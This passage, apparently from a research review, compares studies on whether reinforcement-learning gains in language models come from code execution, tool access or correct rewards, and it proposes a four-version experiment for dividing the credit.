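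These puzzles require long, exact calculation, so they are close to the best case for a tool. On easier problems, writing a program can help even if it is never run, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Koplow and colleagues also did no training, so their result is evidence that running code matters more than the habit of writing it, but it doesn't show what reward adds.

Practical tasks show similar drops. In *SimuVerity* (2026), Opus 4.8's average score on ten engineering simulation tasks fell from 78.46 to 7.88 when it could build and compile a model but not run the simulation. The researchers had chosen tasks on which Opus 4.8 did well with all its tools, which probably exaggerates the drop.

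*OS-Helix* (2026) measures the effects of access to code and of training separately, in an agent that operates a computer by clicking or by running code. Access to code raised the finished agent's success rate from 52.13% to 62.75%. With access held constant, training on examples that mixed clicks and code produced a success rate 3.05 points higher than training on clicks alone. That training was supervised, so the 3.05-point gain doesn't measure the effect of reward.

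*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* offers the closest comparison. It tested two Qwen vision models with and without an image-cropping tool throughout training. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with it and 64.4% after training without it. Qwen3-VL scored 68.1% and 67.8%, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on having a tool. Training with the tool mainly stopped its use from causing errors on questions the models could answer without it, and did little for the questions they still failed without it.

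That study also found that removing execution can itself lower scores. The untrained models scored 5.8 and 13.0 points lower when they were told about the tool but forbidden to use it than when the tool wasn't mentioned.

### Dividing the credit for one strategy

A better experiment would follow one recognisable strategy, such as answering a question by writing a program that checks every candidate. It would compare four versions of the same base model:

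| Version | Reward in training | Do programs run in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | No training |
| Random reward | Coin flip | Yes |
| No execution | Correct answers | No |
| Full training | Correct answers | Yes |

All four would get new problems, the same prompt and a working interpreter in the test. The prompt should ask for programs without promising to run them, so that it suits the version trained without execution. The researchers would count how often each version used the strategy and how often it then succeeded, along with pass@1 and pass@256. They would also test the untrained model without the interpreter. The differences would measure:

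- **Untrained, with and without the interpreter:** what the tool is worth given the model's existing habits.
- **Random reward minus untrained:** what training does without any information about correctness, through clipping, better formatting or luck.
- **Full training minus random reward:** what it adds to know which answers are right.
- **Full training minus no execution:** what it adds to run programs during training.

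These differences overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untrained model uses the strategy in 20% of responses, the random-reward version in 35%, the no-execution version in 15% and the fully trained one in 70%. One way to divide the 50-point rise attributes 15 points to training in general and 35 to correct rewards. Another attributes −5 points to correct rewards without execution and 55 to execution. Both are right, because rewarding correct answers favours programs only if programs succeed, and they succeed more often when they run. A fifth version, with random rewards and no execution, would measure this interaction.

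The −5 is plausible, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up writing less code when it was trained with correct rewards and its code wasn't executed. In earlier experiments, results with random rewards varied widely between runs, so each version would need many runs.

Repeating the experiments on a second model family would show whether the relative contributions of reward and the base model hold beyond one model. Both families should use the strategy at similar rates before training, if changing the prompt can achieve that. Otherwise, a slow rise in the second family might only reflect a lower starting rate.

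Existing studies cover parts of this design:

| Study | Untrained, with tool | Random reward, with tool | Correct reward, no tool | Correct reward, with tool | Second family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | Starting rate only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ZeroTIR | Starting rate only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search-R1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Spurious Rewards* | No | Only without a tool | Yes | No | Yes |
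| Lin and Xu | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhai and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these studies trained a model on random rewards with a working tool. The nearest result is in *MLToolBench* (2026), whose agents use tools to develop machine-learning models. With a reward only for the final outcome, a 35B agent succeeded on 48.0% of familiar tasks. Adding a score for each action raised this to 69.2%. When the researchers shuffled those scores among actions of the same type within a task, the agent still reached 59.2%, so about half the gain didn't depend on crediting the right action. But the agent still received the real reward for outcomes, and the shuffled scores could favour one type of action over another, so a fully random reward might do much less.
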